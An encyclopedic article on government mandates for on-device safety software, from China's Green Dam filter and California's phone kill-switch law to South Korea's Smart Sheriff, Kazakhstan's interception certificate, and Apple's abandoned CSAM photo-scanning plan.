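# Mandated On-Device Safety Software and the Backlash Against It

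## What on-device safety software is and how governments require it

On-device safety software runs on a person's own phone or computer to prevent, detect or label something considered harmful, such as pornography, fraud, stolen phones, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or AI-generated pictures that pass for photographs. Much of it is voluntary, like the antivirus programs people install and the content controls parents switch on. Since 2009 governments have also tried to make it compulsory through mandates. A mandate is a legal duty, or a demand backed by a threat of law, to install such software or build it in. Governments withdrew some mandates within days and narrowed others over years, while some lasted.

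An email provider's spam filter does similar work to a filter built into a phone, but it runs on the provider's server. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) explains that customers consent to the provider's rules when they register, and that the filter improves because millions of them click "report spam". A customer who dislikes the filter can switch providers, and the filter never scans files the customer keeps at home. If a government requires a filter on every phone and owners cannot remove it, the filter can read photographs and notes they never sent or meant to send. Owners cannot avoid it by buying a different phone, because that phone has the filter too.

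### Who controls a phone or computer

The owner of a phone shares control of it with a device maker, a network operator, an operating-system vendor and an app store. One company can fill several of these roles, as Apple does on the iPhone. The device maker decides which software is on the phone when it leaves the factory. Google publishes the source code of its Android operating system, so each maker can ship its own version with its own preinstalled apps. In *An Analysis of Pre-installed Android Software*, Gamba, Rashed and colleagues (2019) collected the built-in software of 1,742 phone models from 214 brands, with the help of 2,748 volunteers. The median Samsung phone had 136 preinstalled apps. Only 9% of the collected app files were on Google Play, Google's app store, so most had not had outside scrutiny. Preinstalled apps are stored in a system area, separate from the apps that the user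 adds. Deleting one often requires root access, the administrator rights that makers normally withhold from owners.

Network operators add their own apps through deals with phone makers. They can also refuse service to a handset by its IMEI, a number that identifies each device. Sanchar Saathi, an Indian government service against phone fraud and theft, has led to the blocking of 3.7 million devices, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Orders Smartphone Makers to Preload Sanchar Saathi Cybersecurity App*.

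The operating-system vendor, Apple or Google on nearly all smartphones, sets the rules every app runs under and can change them with an update. From 2027, Google will require Android developers to register with it, pay a fee and show government identification, according to Keep Android Open, a group that campaigns against the change. Courts sometimes limit this power. In August 2026, US judge James Donato ordered Google to remove extra steps and warnings for installing rival app stores (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google ordered to remove scary warnings when installing third-party app stores*).

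App stores choose which apps to carry, and governments influence that choice. The New Indian Express' *Govt orders removal of two e-rickshaw apps amid remote shutdown concerns* (2026) reported that stores removed two apps in July 2026 after the Indian government ordered it over fears that someone could use them to shut down electric rickshaws remotely. Users can add apps and change settings within the limits that all these companies set. They have more freedom on most personal computers, where they can replace the whole operating system. A government that wants software on every phone can therefore instruct a handful of companies and has little reason to instruct the owners.

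### The five functions

A mandate can require software to filter, track, scan, block or label. One product often does several of these.

Filtering software checks content, such as a web address, a page of text or an image, before it reaches the screen. It blocks whatever is on a list or is flagged by a classifier, a trained model that sorts content into categories such as nude and not nude. A classifier can recognize pictures that were not in its training data, but it makes errors at rates that testers can measure. One that wrongly flagged one harmless photo in a thousand would flag about five on a phone that held 5,000. Filtering does not require sending anything off the device. The UK government, in *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, says companies must provide the nudity filter it wants on children's phones "without threatening privacy or collecting any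 data".

Tracking software reads data about the device and its use, such as an identifying number, location, call log, or contact list. It has to send some of this data off the phone to be useful to whoever runs it. Gamba and colleagues found preinstalled apps that collected location, contacts, and details of emails and phone calls. Government apps can be much narrower. India's Department of Telecommunications, in *DoT issues directions for pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App in mobile handsets* (2025), described an app that lets citizens use an IMEI to check whether a handset is genuine or blacklisted, report suspected fraud, and see which mobile connections are in their name.

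Scanning software searches private content for targeted material and, in most designs, raises an alert when it finds some. Providers have long scanned content on their servers, but they cannot do this with end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can unscramble. Client-side scanning instead checks content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) likens it to someone reading a letter before it goes into the envelope.

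Scanners find copies of known images using a perceptual hash, a short code that an algorithm computes from a picture. Similar-looking pictures get the same or nearly the same code, so a resized copy still matches. A provider can store the codes without storing the pictures, which matters because possessing CSAM is a crime in many countries. Scanners use classifiers for new images, which hashes cannot find, and for most text and video. Both methods sometimes flag innocent material.

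Abelson and colleagues describe two kinds of scanning system, server-based and client-side. In both, a provider chooses a hashing algorithm and gives it to a curator, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. The curator returns a list of codes for the illegal images in its collection. In a server-based system, the provider compares each upload with that list, may pass suspected matches to human reviewers, and may report confirmed ones to the police, depending on local law. In a client-side system, every phone receives the list in an ordinary software update and makes the comparison itself. A suspected match is then likely to go to a server for a second automated check, and perhaps to a person. If a picture does not match, little or nothing leaves the phone.

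In some client-side designs, the phone only warns the user or notifies a parent. A filter and a scanner can therefore work the same way until the last step. A scanner on a phone has less information than one on a server because it cannot compare messages across millions of accounts. Abelson and colleagues note that Europol, the EU's police agency, searches text using a list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns. They expect that such a list would flag many law-abiding hunters, gun collectors and writers if it were used on ordinary people's phones.

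Blocking software prevents an action or disables a device. It can stop a camera from taking a nude picture, an operating system from running an unregistered app, or a stolen phone from starting. To do this, the software may check an image, an app's signature or a command from the owner. If the rule is already on the phone, no data needs to leave it. The British firm SafeToNet says its HarmBlock product, which stops children from seeing or filming explicit content, works without any data entering or leaving the application. Locking a stolen phone is different because someone has to send the phone a signal that it is stolen.

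Labeling software attaches a machine-readable statement to a user or a piece of content so that other software can act on it. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, requires operating systems to label users with an age signal, a message that gives an app the user's age bracket. During device setup, an adult user or a child's parent enters the user's birth date or age. The operating system converts this into one of four brackets (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over) and gives the bracket to app stores and developers that request it. The law firm Kelley Drye points out in *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* that the law does not require the operating-system provider to verify the age.

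Labels on content carry provenance data, which is machine-readable information about which device or AI system made the content and when. This information may be stored in metadata attached to the file or in a watermark, a signal hidden in the content itself. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a 2026 California bill also counts the history of later modifications as provenance data and requires a format compatible with widely adopted standards. A camera can add provenance data without analyzing the picture, because it needs only its own name and the time. The label then leaves the device with every file the user shares, as intended.

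### The legal forms

Governments have required these functions in four legal forms. India used an order to manufacturers, which a ministry can issue or withdraw without a vote. On November 28, 2025, India's Department of Telecommunications directed makers and importers to preinstall Sanchar Saathi on all handsets for use in India, relying on powers it already held under telecom security rules. The app had to be visible at first setup, with its functions "not disabled or restricted". For phones already on their way to shops, companies were to try to add the app through software updates. They had 90 days to comply and 120 days to report. According to a Reuters report carried by Outlook Business, the department sent the order privately and the app was to be non-removable. The public announcement came on December 1. Vision IAS's *DoT walks back Sanchar Saathi pre-installation directive following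 uproar* (2025) records that the department had reversed the order by December 4.

A statute takes longer to pass and settles more details in advance. The amended text of California's age-signal law, published in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), covers anyone who develops, licenses or controls the operating system of a computer, phone or other general-purpose device. It exempts those who distribute software under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Providers may send only the minimum information necessary and may not share the signal for other purposes. Penalties run up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Legislators passed these amendments in August 2026, and the governor approved them on September 10. They were able to change the law before any company had to comply because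 its text was public and its start date was far off.

Lawmakers can also put the duty on a company that makes neither the device nor the software but runs a service people use to get or share things. From January 1, 2027, a 2025 California law on AI transparency, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 853* (2025), bars websites that offer generative AI systems for download from knowingly offering one that fails to put the required disclosures in its output. The rule matters most for open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Their developers cannot recall them after release, and users can remove built-in safeguards through further training, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). The download site is therefore one of the few remaining points where a law can impose requirements. A law of September 30, 2026 extended the act's disclosure duties from AI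 systems with more than a million monthly users to any system publicly accessible in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

On June 8, 2026, the UK government asked Apple and Google to block nude images on children's devices within three months. If they did not, it would legislate, with fines and, as a last resort, possible criminal liability for executives. On September 9, a day after the deadline, the government said in *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* that the companies' progress was insufficient and that it would prepare legislation, but would reconsider if they acted on their own. Such a request can change what is on people's phones before Parliament votes, and it leaves opponents no legal text to amend or challenge in court.

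### Four questions for every case

A mandate's function and legal form aren't enough to show whether it is acceptable or alarming. Antivirus software reads nearly every file on a computer and compares it with a list that a company controls remotely, yet few people object. Abelson and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of software by whose interest they serve: antivirus protects the user, while client-side scanning acts against the user. This difference is easier to check by asking whether the user can turn the software off, whether it reports to anyone, who can change what it looks for, and who can inspect it.

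Whether a user can turn the software off may depend on who the user is. Under Britain's plan, only an adult can turn off the nudity filter, by passing an age check. Users cannot turn off California's age signal, but a parent can enter any age and the operating system will pass on the matching age bracket.

Safety software may lead to records about its users even where a government promises that it reports nothing. A nudity filter that only hides pictures does not report what it detects, but an adult who wants to turn it off has to prove their age to someone, and that check may leave a record.

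People the user never deals with often decide what the software searches for. In a hash-based scanner, the curator adds codes to the list and an update delivers them, and the phone's owner cannot tell from a code which picture it represents. This could allow scope creep, the later use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Abelson and colleagues argue that only policy decisions keep a CSAM scanner from searching for other material that interests governments, and that a software update would be enough to extend it from photos to voice, text or video.

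Inspection can mean reading the code, testing the software or auditing the list, and each can be closed to outsiders. Microsoft offers PhotoDNA, its perceptual hashing tool, only under a nondisclosure agreement. An independent auditor can hardly check a list of CSAM codes against the original images where possessing those images is a crime. Software on a phone is in one way more open than software on a server, because at least part of the matching system has to be on the phone, where a skilled person may be able to extract it. Abelson and colleagues consider this a danger, but it also gives independent researchers a chance to test a supplier's promises, as they did with Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos on iPhones.

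## Filters, monitoring apps and anti-theft locks, 2009 to 2020

### Green Dam in China, 2009

Researchers first tested a supplier's promises on a national scale in June 2009, after China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology required new computers to come with a filter called Green Dam Youth Escort. The order, a circular dated May 19, covered every computer sold in mainland China after July 1, whether the maker was Chinese or foreign. Companies had sold nearly 40 million computers in China in 2008. Makers also had to keep a copy of the filter in the recovery partition, the part of a disk used to restore a damaged system, and report how many machines they shipped with it. The ministry posted the circular on its website only on June 9, a day after The Wall Street Journal broke the story, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC) in *Chinese Government Requires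 Censorship Software To Accompany Computers Sold After July 1* (2009).

The ministry said it wanted to protect young people from harmful material, and it had paid for a year of free public use. It was unclear whether makers had to install the filter or could include it on a CD in the box. Anyone with the administrator password could uninstall it. OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam*, by a group of university researchers who study internet censorship, argues that this option made little difference in practice, since many people never remove preinstalled software or change its default settings.

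Green Dam's image filter looked for large areas of skin color and made an exception for close-ups of faces. Its text filter watched what the user typed, in word processors and email as well as browsers, and closed the application when it found a banned phrase. Its address filter compared each site with lists of forbidden and permitted ones. Wolchok, Yao and Halderman decrypted the lists at the University of Michigan and reported in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (2009) that they contained obscenities but also references to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government bans. Several address lists appeared to come from CyberSitter, an American filtering product. The developers had also shipped an encrypted CyberSitter news bulletin from 2004, probably by accident.

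The filter did its stated job badly. The OpenNet Initiative's testers browsed many pornography sites, and the only picture they saw it block was a photograph of a face in a news article. An update around June 12 removed most of the filtering categories. The filter still blocked political and religious content but no longer blocked the pornography they tried, which the testers thought was probably a mistake. After someone had visited a banned site, typing the first letter of its address could shut down the whole browser, because the browser's suggestions then included the banned address.

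The Michigan team found more serious problems in less than 12 hours of testing. Green Dam copied web addresses into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that they would fit. A website could take control of the computer by sending the browser to an address long enough to spill into neighboring memory. The filter also downloaded its updates over an unencrypted connection, so an outsider who impersonated the update server could install other software. The developers quietly fixed the first flaw within days, but Wolchok and colleagues took just over an hour to find another in the corrected version.

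Researchers were less certain about surveillance. Wolchok and colleagues wrote that the software could optionally report blocked content to the authorities. The OpenNet Initiative found that it logged every site visited, but found no evidence that the log left the computer. The group worried more that an automatic update could turn the filter into a monitoring tool without the user's knowledge.

The order met opposition in China and abroad. In surveys by four Chinese web portals, more than four in five respondents said they would not use the software or would uninstall it. Two Chinese law scholars wrote to the State Council, China's cabinet, arguing that the order restricted free expression and broke competition law. The state-run China Daily asked in an editorial whether software developers were qualified to decide what to block. Nineteen foreign trade associations asked the ministry to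 reconsider, and two US cabinet-level officials questioned whether the order complied with World Trade Organization rules.

On June 30, the day before the deadline, the ministry postponed the requirement. Its spokesperson said companies had complained of a heavy workload and too little time, but did not cite the security flaws as a reason, according to CECC's *Chinese Government Delays Pre-Installation of Censorship Software on Computers Sold in China*. On August 13 the minister, Li Yizhong, said the government would not force the filter on ordinary consumers. Mail & Guardian's *China drops Green Dam web-filtering system* (2009) reported that he called the idea that every new computer needed it "a misunderstanding" caused by badly written rules. A diplomatic cable, US Embassy Beijing's *China Officially "Uninstalls" Green Dam Internet* (2009), attributes the reversal to backlash from industry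 and the public and to foreign governments. Acer and Lenovo had already complied. Apple had obtained an early waiver, reportedly because the filter did not run on its operating system.

Schools, internet cafes and other public places still had to install Green Dam, and the government eventually put it on 20 million of their computers. One Beijing school removed it from most of its machines because it conflicted with administrative software, according to InternetNews' *Another Nail in the Coffin for Green Dam?*. By July 2010, state media had reported that government funding had stopped. One of the two suppliers had reportedly halted its services for lack of money, while the other said in Xinhua's *Green Dam supplier refutes "closure" rumors* (2010) that it had never stopped providing support.

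In 2009, an industry analyst warned the US embassy that the minister's talk of consumer choice left room for a rule requiring makers to offer filters. China adopted such a rule in October 2020. Article 69 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Protection of Minors* (2020), as translated in China Daily, requires makers and sellers of smart devices either to install protection software for minors or to tell users prominently how to get it. The rule is a weaker form of the universal mandate that failed in 2009. It names no product, so makers can comply with their own software. By April 2025, Huawei, Oppo and other brands had built in a "child mode" that parents can switch on, according to *New phone 'child mode' feature to boost children's online safety* (Cao, 2025).

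### California's anti-theft law, 2014

California required smartphones to have an anti-theft lock that left the owner in control. Under SB 962, smartphones made on or after July 1, 2015 and sold in the state had to include a way to make their essential features unusable to anyone but an authorized user, according to the committee analysis in the California Assembly's *SB 962* (2014). The press called this a kill switch. Apple had introduced one, Activation Lock, in September 2013. It ties an iPhone to its owner's account on Apple's servers. A thief can erase the phone, but it won't work again until it contacts those servers and someone enters the owner's password.

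The law made the lock the default but let the owner decline it. According to Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017), an authorized user could disable it at any time, and only that user or someone the user had chosen could do so. Models introduced before 2015 were exempt if their makers could not reasonably re-engineer them. A shop that knowingly sold a noncompliant phone risked a civil penalty of $500 to $2,500 for each sale. Only public prosecutors could seek the penalty, according to the California Legislature's *SB 962* (2014).

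The wireless industry opposed the bill at first. Its trade association, CTIA, argued that separate technology mandates in each state would stifle innovation. In April 2014 it announced a voluntary commitment from companies including Apple, Samsung, AT&T and Verizon to put free anti-theft tools on phones made after July 2015, as Fortune's *Is a mandatory kill switch the solution to smartphone theft?* (2014) reported. Carriers also warned that hackers could use a kill switch to disable phones, including those of public safety officials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to writing a specific technical solution into law because technology changes faster than legislation.

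California's smartphone anti-theft bill failed on its first vote, then passed the state Senate 26 to 8. By the time the governor signed it in August 2014, Apple, Google, Samsung, Microsoft, AT&T and Verizon had dropped their opposition, according to the signing announcement in oblogdee's *California Governor Signs Landmark Leno Bill Addressing Smartphone Theft* (2014). Most had little reason left to oppose it, since they had already promised to supply similar tools from the same month.

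Smartphone thefts fell, but much of the drop came before California's law took effect. SC Media's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of kill switch* reported figures that the New York attorney general released in February 2015. iPhone thefts had dropped by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco, and London's monthly average of phone thefts had halved since September 2013. SC Media dates the two American declines from January 2013 to December 2014, while Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015) dates them to the 12 months after Apple introduced its lock, but both periods ended before the law was in force.

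A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the lock's effect from everything else that affects street crime, but London police data allow a better test because Samsung phones can serve as a comparison group. *Stop Thief! How data can help prevent mobile phone theft* (Ruda, Bradon and Halpern, 2014) covered the 100 days after Apple released iOS 7, which introduced stronger security. It reported that thefts of Apple phones fell from roughly double Samsung's to about 50% more. A reader of its chart disputed this, putting the ratio at about four to one before the release and three to one after, with Apple thefts falling from some 155 a day to 120. On either reading, Apple phones became less attractive to steal relative to Samsung's, but the remote lock's effect cannot be isolated because iOS 7 also encouraged owners to set a passcode.

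Other American cities did not match the pattern. DeGrasse, in *Does the kill switch work?*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal analysis of iPhone thefts almost two years after Apple introduced its lock. Thefts had fallen substantially in San Francisco and Oakland but had barely changed in Austin and Seattle. DeGrasse suggests that thieves could still sell locked phones for parts and knew that many owners had never switched the lock on. The second explanation supports California's decision to make the lock the default.

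Consumer Reports estimated that 2.1 million Americans had phones stolen in 2014, down from 3.1 million in 2013, but Benton's *Smartphone thefts are way down. Here’s why* points out that the magazine changed its method between the two surveys. In San Francisco, smartphone robberies fell by 22% from 2015 to 2016 and were 50% below their 2013 level, according to ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law* (2017). Officials credited the law, but the attorney general's figures showed that the city's phone robberies had fallen 27% by the end of 2014. If the two counts are comparable, about half of the decline came before the law took effect. CalWatchdog's *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (2015) reported that makers planned to sell phones that met California's standard across the country, which made it hard for researchers to compare California with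 other states. The evidence that the locks reduced theft is therefore stronger than the evidence that the law did. The law probably helped most by turning the locks on for people who would not have done so themselves.

### Smart Sheriff in South Korea, 2015 to 2017

A South Korean rule that took effect in April 2015 required network operators to provide a means of blocking harmful content on minors' phones and to notify a parent if it stopped working. The rule did not name a product, and families could choose among more than a dozen apps. The most popular, Smart Sheriff, came from the Korean Mobile Internet Business Association (MOIBA), a consortium of operators and phone makers. The regulator behind the rule had also supported the app. *Are the Kids Alright?* (2015), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, puts the funding for Smart Sheriff and a second app that monitored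 messages at 3.18 billion won, about $2.7 million.

Parents registered for Smart Sheriff with both phone numbers, the child's name, sex and date of birth, and a PIN. They could then see which apps the child used and for how long, block some of them, and set hours when the phone would not work. To filter websites, Smart Sheriff read the browser's history and sent the address of every page to MOIBA's server, which returned a score that determined whether the page was blocked. This gave MOIBA a complete browsing record for each child. A filter can do the same check on the phone without sending any data elsewhere.

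In 2015 two teams, one convened by Citizen Lab and the other from the German security company Cure53, audited the app separately and together found 26 security flaws and design problems. The app sent names, birth dates and phone numbers without encryption. It treated a phone number as proof of identity, so someone who knew a child's number could request the child's name, age and usage statistics from the server, change settings or disable the phone. Because the server did not limit requests, an attacker could have tried numbers in bulk and taken over nearly every account. Children could also switch the app off easily.

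By then Smart Sheriff no longer did what the rule required. MOIBA had disabled website filtering in May 2015, citing children's privacy, but the app kept sending the addresses of visited pages to its server. Parents could still use the monitoring and time limits, which the rule had never required. Citizen Lab concluded that official promotion of the app had, in practice, turned a duty to block content into a duty to monitor children. The only other country it knew to have taken a similar step was Japan, which gave citizens a clear way to opt out.

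Citizen Lab told MOIBA about the flaws on August 3, 2015, and waited until September 20 to publish. Within three days, MOIBA released an update that encrypted the connection, but the new version appeared to accept certificates that anyone could create, which left it open to impersonation. By the publication date, MOIBA said it had fixed 16 problems. In early November, a senior official at the regulator said Smart Sheriff was no longer in Google's app store and existing users should switch to other programs.

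Families were still legally required to have a monitoring app after this one was gone, so in a follow-up that November Citizen Lab urged the makers of the alternatives to secure their products. Two years later, Citizen Lab's *Safer Without* (2017) described serious flaws in Smart Dream, another MOIBA app, which let parents monitor messages and online searches. The flaws could have given strangers access to both. MOIBA fixed most of them after a private warning. A summary of the later audits, Citizen Lab's *Serious Vulnerabilities Discovered in South Korean Parental Apps*, has a section headed "New app, same flaws" and still treats such apps as a government requirement.

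### Kazakhstan's national security certificate, 2015 to 2020

Kazakhstan's government tried to change how people's devices verify the identity of websites. When a browser opens an encrypted page, the site sends a certificate, a file that identifies the site and contains a key for setting up the encryption. The browser accepts the certificate only if it traces back to a root certificate on a list stored in the browser or operating system. Whoever controls a trusted root can issue a certificate for any site, so browser makers vet the organizations whose roots they list.

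The government created its own root certificate, called it a national security certificate, and told people to install it. On a device that trusted this root certificate, an internet provider could intercept a connection to Facebook and present a false Facebook certificate, which the browser would accept without warning. The provider could then decrypt the user's password or message, read or alter it, and encrypt it again before passing it to the real Facebook. People who had not installed the root certificate would see an error or fail to reach the site. The certificate was a small file, not a program whose code auditors could examine, and it exposed users by design rather than through a flaw.

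In late 2015 Kazakhtelecom, the country's largest provider, announced that users would have to install the certificate from January 1, 2016. The government also asked Mozilla to add the certificate to Firefox's built-in list, so that Firefox users would not have to install it themselves. Mozilla refused after learning of the plan to intercept traffic. The attempt to make people install the certificate by hand then failed after organizations took legal action.

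In July 2019 providers again told customers to install a certificate, this time starting in the capital. Researchers at the University of Michigan, including Halderman of the Green Dam study, detected the interception and measured it from inside and outside the country. It targeted 37 web domains, mostly social media and communication services, and ran on and off for 21 days. The government stopped it in early August and described it as a test. On August 21 Google and Mozilla blocked the certificate in Chrome and Firefox, even for people who had installed it themselves, and Apple did the same in Safari. The blocks came about two weeks after the interception had stopped, but they made that certificate useless for another attempt.

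The government issued a new certificate in December 2020 and called the operation a cybersecurity exercise. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla blocked it within two weeks. The block protected users from silent interception, but if a provider kept intercepting a site, its customers could no longer open that site in those companies' browsers unless they bypassed the provider's network. The companies also had no power over the law that let the government issue more certificates.

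Smart Sheriff is the clearest evidence that published flaws can discredit an app without ending the mandate behind it. Officials can respond to a flaw by ordering a patch or recommending another product, and South Korea's regulator recommended another product. In China, Green Dam's flaws were one of several complaints that put pressure on the ministry, which backed down on home computers but kept the requirement for schools. Fixing an app's flaws does little for people who object to being monitored at all, so security audits alone cannot settle their objection.

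## Apple's plan to scan photos on the phone, 2021 to 2023

On August 5, 2021, Apple announced a plan to check for CSAM on people's own devices as they uploaded pictures to iCloud Photos, its online photo store. No law required the scanner, but it belongs in a history of mandates because it was the most carefully engineered client-side scanner anyone had announced, and its failure has influenced the debate over later proposals, including European and British plans for legal orders to scan private messages.

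New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* separates the photo scanner from two features Apple announced with it: warnings about sexually explicit pictures in children's messages, and new guidance in its search tools. Abelson and colleagues suspect that the joint announcement confused the public debate. The message warnings used a classifier and never sent a report to Apple, while the scanner used a list of known images and could lead to a report to the authorities.

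Other companies already searched uploaded photos on their own servers. In *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), Apple argued that matching photos on the device was more private, because Apple would learn about a user's photos only if the account held a collection of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Kazakhstan's certificate had exposed everything a user sent to a targeted website, whereas Apple wanted to expose only illegal pictures and used cryptography to limit what its own staff could see.

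### How the scanner was meant to work

Child-safety organizations would supply the hashes, since Apple could not lawfully hold the images. In a security review, Apple (2021) assumed that someone might add other pictures to a list by mistake or under pressure. It would therefore keep only hashes submitted independently by at least two organizations under different governments. Apple would encrypt the resulting list and ship the same copy to every user as part of the operating system. Users could compare a short fingerprint of the list on their phone with one that Apple published. Outside auditors could visit Apple to confirm that the list contained only hashes the organizations had in common.

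Apple's perceptual hash, NeuralHash, used a neural network to turn each picture into a 96-bit number. Like other perceptual hashes, it could match only copies of known pictures.

When a user uploaded a photo, the phone would compute its NeuralHash and compare it with the encrypted list through private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the items two lists share without revealing the rest. Neither the phone's owner nor anyone examining the phone could read the result. Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) explains that Apple used a new variant that revealed the shared items only if their number exceeded a set threshold.

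The phone would put the unreadable result in a file called a safety voucher and upload it with the photo. The voucher would also hold the photo's hash and a low-resolution copy of the photo, under two layers of encryption. Apple's servers could open the outer layer only if the hash was on the list. Opening the inner layer would require a key that the phone had split into shares, and each matching voucher would supply one share.

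This way of dividing a key is called threshold secret sharing. A straight line illustrates the principle, because two points determine it but one point leaves infinitely many possible lines. More complicated curves need more points. In Apple's example, a secret is split into a thousand shares with a threshold of ten, so any ten shares recover the secret but nine reveal nothing about it.

Apple expected to set its first threshold at 30 matching images. It also wanted to avoid knowing how many matches an account had below that threshold, so each phone would sometimes replace a real voucher with a synthetic one containing only noise. Apple could not tell synthetic vouchers from real matches while an account was below the threshold.

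Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could open the matching vouchers and see the low-resolution copies, but it would learn nothing about the other photos. Apple's servers would check the copies with a second, independent perceptual hash, and human reviewers would then look at them. If the reviewers confirmed CSAM, Apple would disable the account and report the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which works with the police. Users could appeal to get their accounts back.

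The scanner processed only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, so users could avoid it by turning that service off. This gave them more control than Green Dam's address filter or Smart Sheriff's browsing log had, but they had to give up the service's photo storage.

### How the threshold lowers false flags

Apple said the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. It had compared 100 million photographs that were not CSAM with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It found none in a separate test on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. For its calculation, Apple assumed a higher rate of one false match per million photos. It called this a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, although the assumed rate was about 33 times the rate in the first test.

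Suppose an innocent person has 100,000 photos and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. On average, that person would have 0.1 false matches. The table shows how quickly the risk falls as the threshold rises.

| False matches needed to flag the account | Chance that this library has that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 214 |
| 3 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 13 million |
| 8 | 1 in 4 trillion |

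If 100 million people had libraries like this, a threshold of one match would flag about 9.5 million of them. A threshold of eight would meet Apple's target. Apple chose 30 because it also assumed every library was larger than the largest that existed. At the assumed error rate, a person would need nearly six million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

These figures assume that one false match in a library does not make another more likely. That may not be true of real photo libraries, because people photograph the same faces and rooms repeatedly. If some feature of a face causes one accidental match, other pictures of that face may match too. The threshold then gives less protection than the table suggests, and the second hash and the human reviewers have to catch more of the errors.

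### What researchers found in NeuralHash

Researchers could test NeuralHash, the scanner's hash function, before the scanner launched because a version was already on phones running iOS 14. Abelson and colleagues report that outsiders took barely two weeks to reverse engineer it. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous developers had altered pictures to match the hashes of unrelated pictures and released a toolkit for making more. Researchers also showed that small changes to a picture could prevent a match.

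Some pairs of different, unaltered images shared a hash. Abelson and colleagues show two such pairs from ImageNet, a research collection of 14 million pictures. Accidental matches were rare, given the collection's roughly 98 trillion possible pairs, but a perfectly random 96-bit hash would almost certainly have produced none.

Someone could have tried to use the altered pictures to frame an innocent person. The attacker would have needed the hash of a listed image, which Apple's encryption hid, and a way to get enough matching pictures into the victim's iCloud library. The pictures would also have had to match on the second hash, which Apple kept secret, and look like child abuse to a human reviewer. A more practical attack was to flood the reviewers with false alarms, which protesters or people who distribute CSAM could have tried with the published toolkit.

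Later work weakened the statistical case for NeuralHash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, hashed 202,599 unaltered photos of celebrity faces and found 12 cases of different pictures having the same hash. The first appeared after about 70,000 photos, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash would need about 280 trillion. A set of pictures without people produced no such matches.

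In a good hash, each bit is 0 or 1 about equally often, and one bit gives no information about another. For faces, many NeuralHash bits favored one value, and about 14% of the pairs of bits agreed or disagreed more often than independent bits would. As a result, the 96-bit hash performed like an ideal hash of only about 31 bits.

By that estimate, a new face photo would have roughly a 0.06% chance of accidentally matching a list of a million hashes of similar face photos. A library of 100,000 portraits would produce nearly 60 false matches, about twice Apple's threshold for review. This is a pessimistic case, since celebrity portraits resemble one another more than ordinary photos do. Apple's test against NCMEC's real list had found only three false matches in 100 million photos. The calculation shows that the one-in-a-trillion figure depends heavily on what people photograph, which can't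 be seen from Apple's published average.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that a threshold and human review can greatly reduce the number of people wrongly flagged. They did not have access to CSAM, so they could not measure the error rate for the system's intended use. Apple reproduced all their results and said it was looking for solutions. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, but the company has not disclosed what it is now used for. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which many companies run on their servers, also produced false matches on faces, so moving a scanner off the phone would not eliminate false matches.

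A scanner could also have a hidden second target. Abelson and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter an abuse image until its hash matched that of a political photograph, then get the altered image onto the list. Anyone inspecting the source image would see genuine CSAM, but the scanner would also match the political photograph. An attacker who controlled the hashing model's training could instead make the model give any photo of a chosen person the hash of a listed abuse image. Later research demonstrated that a second target can be hidden in a hashing model.

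Apple's requirement that two organizations submit each hash would not stop an attack through the model, because every entry on the list would be genuine. Apple's human reviewers might stop it, since they would see a photo of a person where they expected child abuse, and Apple had instructed them not to report such pictures. But by then Apple's staff would have seen private photos, and a government that had arranged the attack might also try to coerce the reviewers.

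### The argument of "Bugs in Our Pockets"

Abelson and 13 colleagues, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of modern cryptography, published their analysis in October 2021. They argued that any client-side scanner would face the same difficulties as Apple's, however well it was designed.

A scanner on a phone crosses the boundary between private and shared data. Apple chose to limit its scanner to photos bound for iCloud, but it could reverse that choice.

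Police usually need a court's permission to tap a suspect's phone, but a universal scanner searches everyone without a warrant or suspicion. Abelson and colleagues therefore classify it as bulk interception, even when it reports very little. They add that cost limits surveillance. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, and a scanner already on every phone would make searching cheap.

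Abelson and colleagues argue that the public cannot check what the scanner looks for, since even an auditor has to trust whoever curates the list of targets. Apple's two-organization rule made it harder to add a forbidden target, but governments can cooperate. The researchers ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list.

Their fourth premise is that governments will press for broader scanning and that companies give way. Apple had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centers controlled by a state-owned company. In September 2021 it removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. Apple promised to refuse any request to search for other material, but under the same pressure it could lower the threshold or change the list.

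The argument also depends on attackers being able to practice against the part of the scanner on their own phones. The system would also rely on more people and computers, including the curators, Apple's reviewers and the update process, and a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack any of them.

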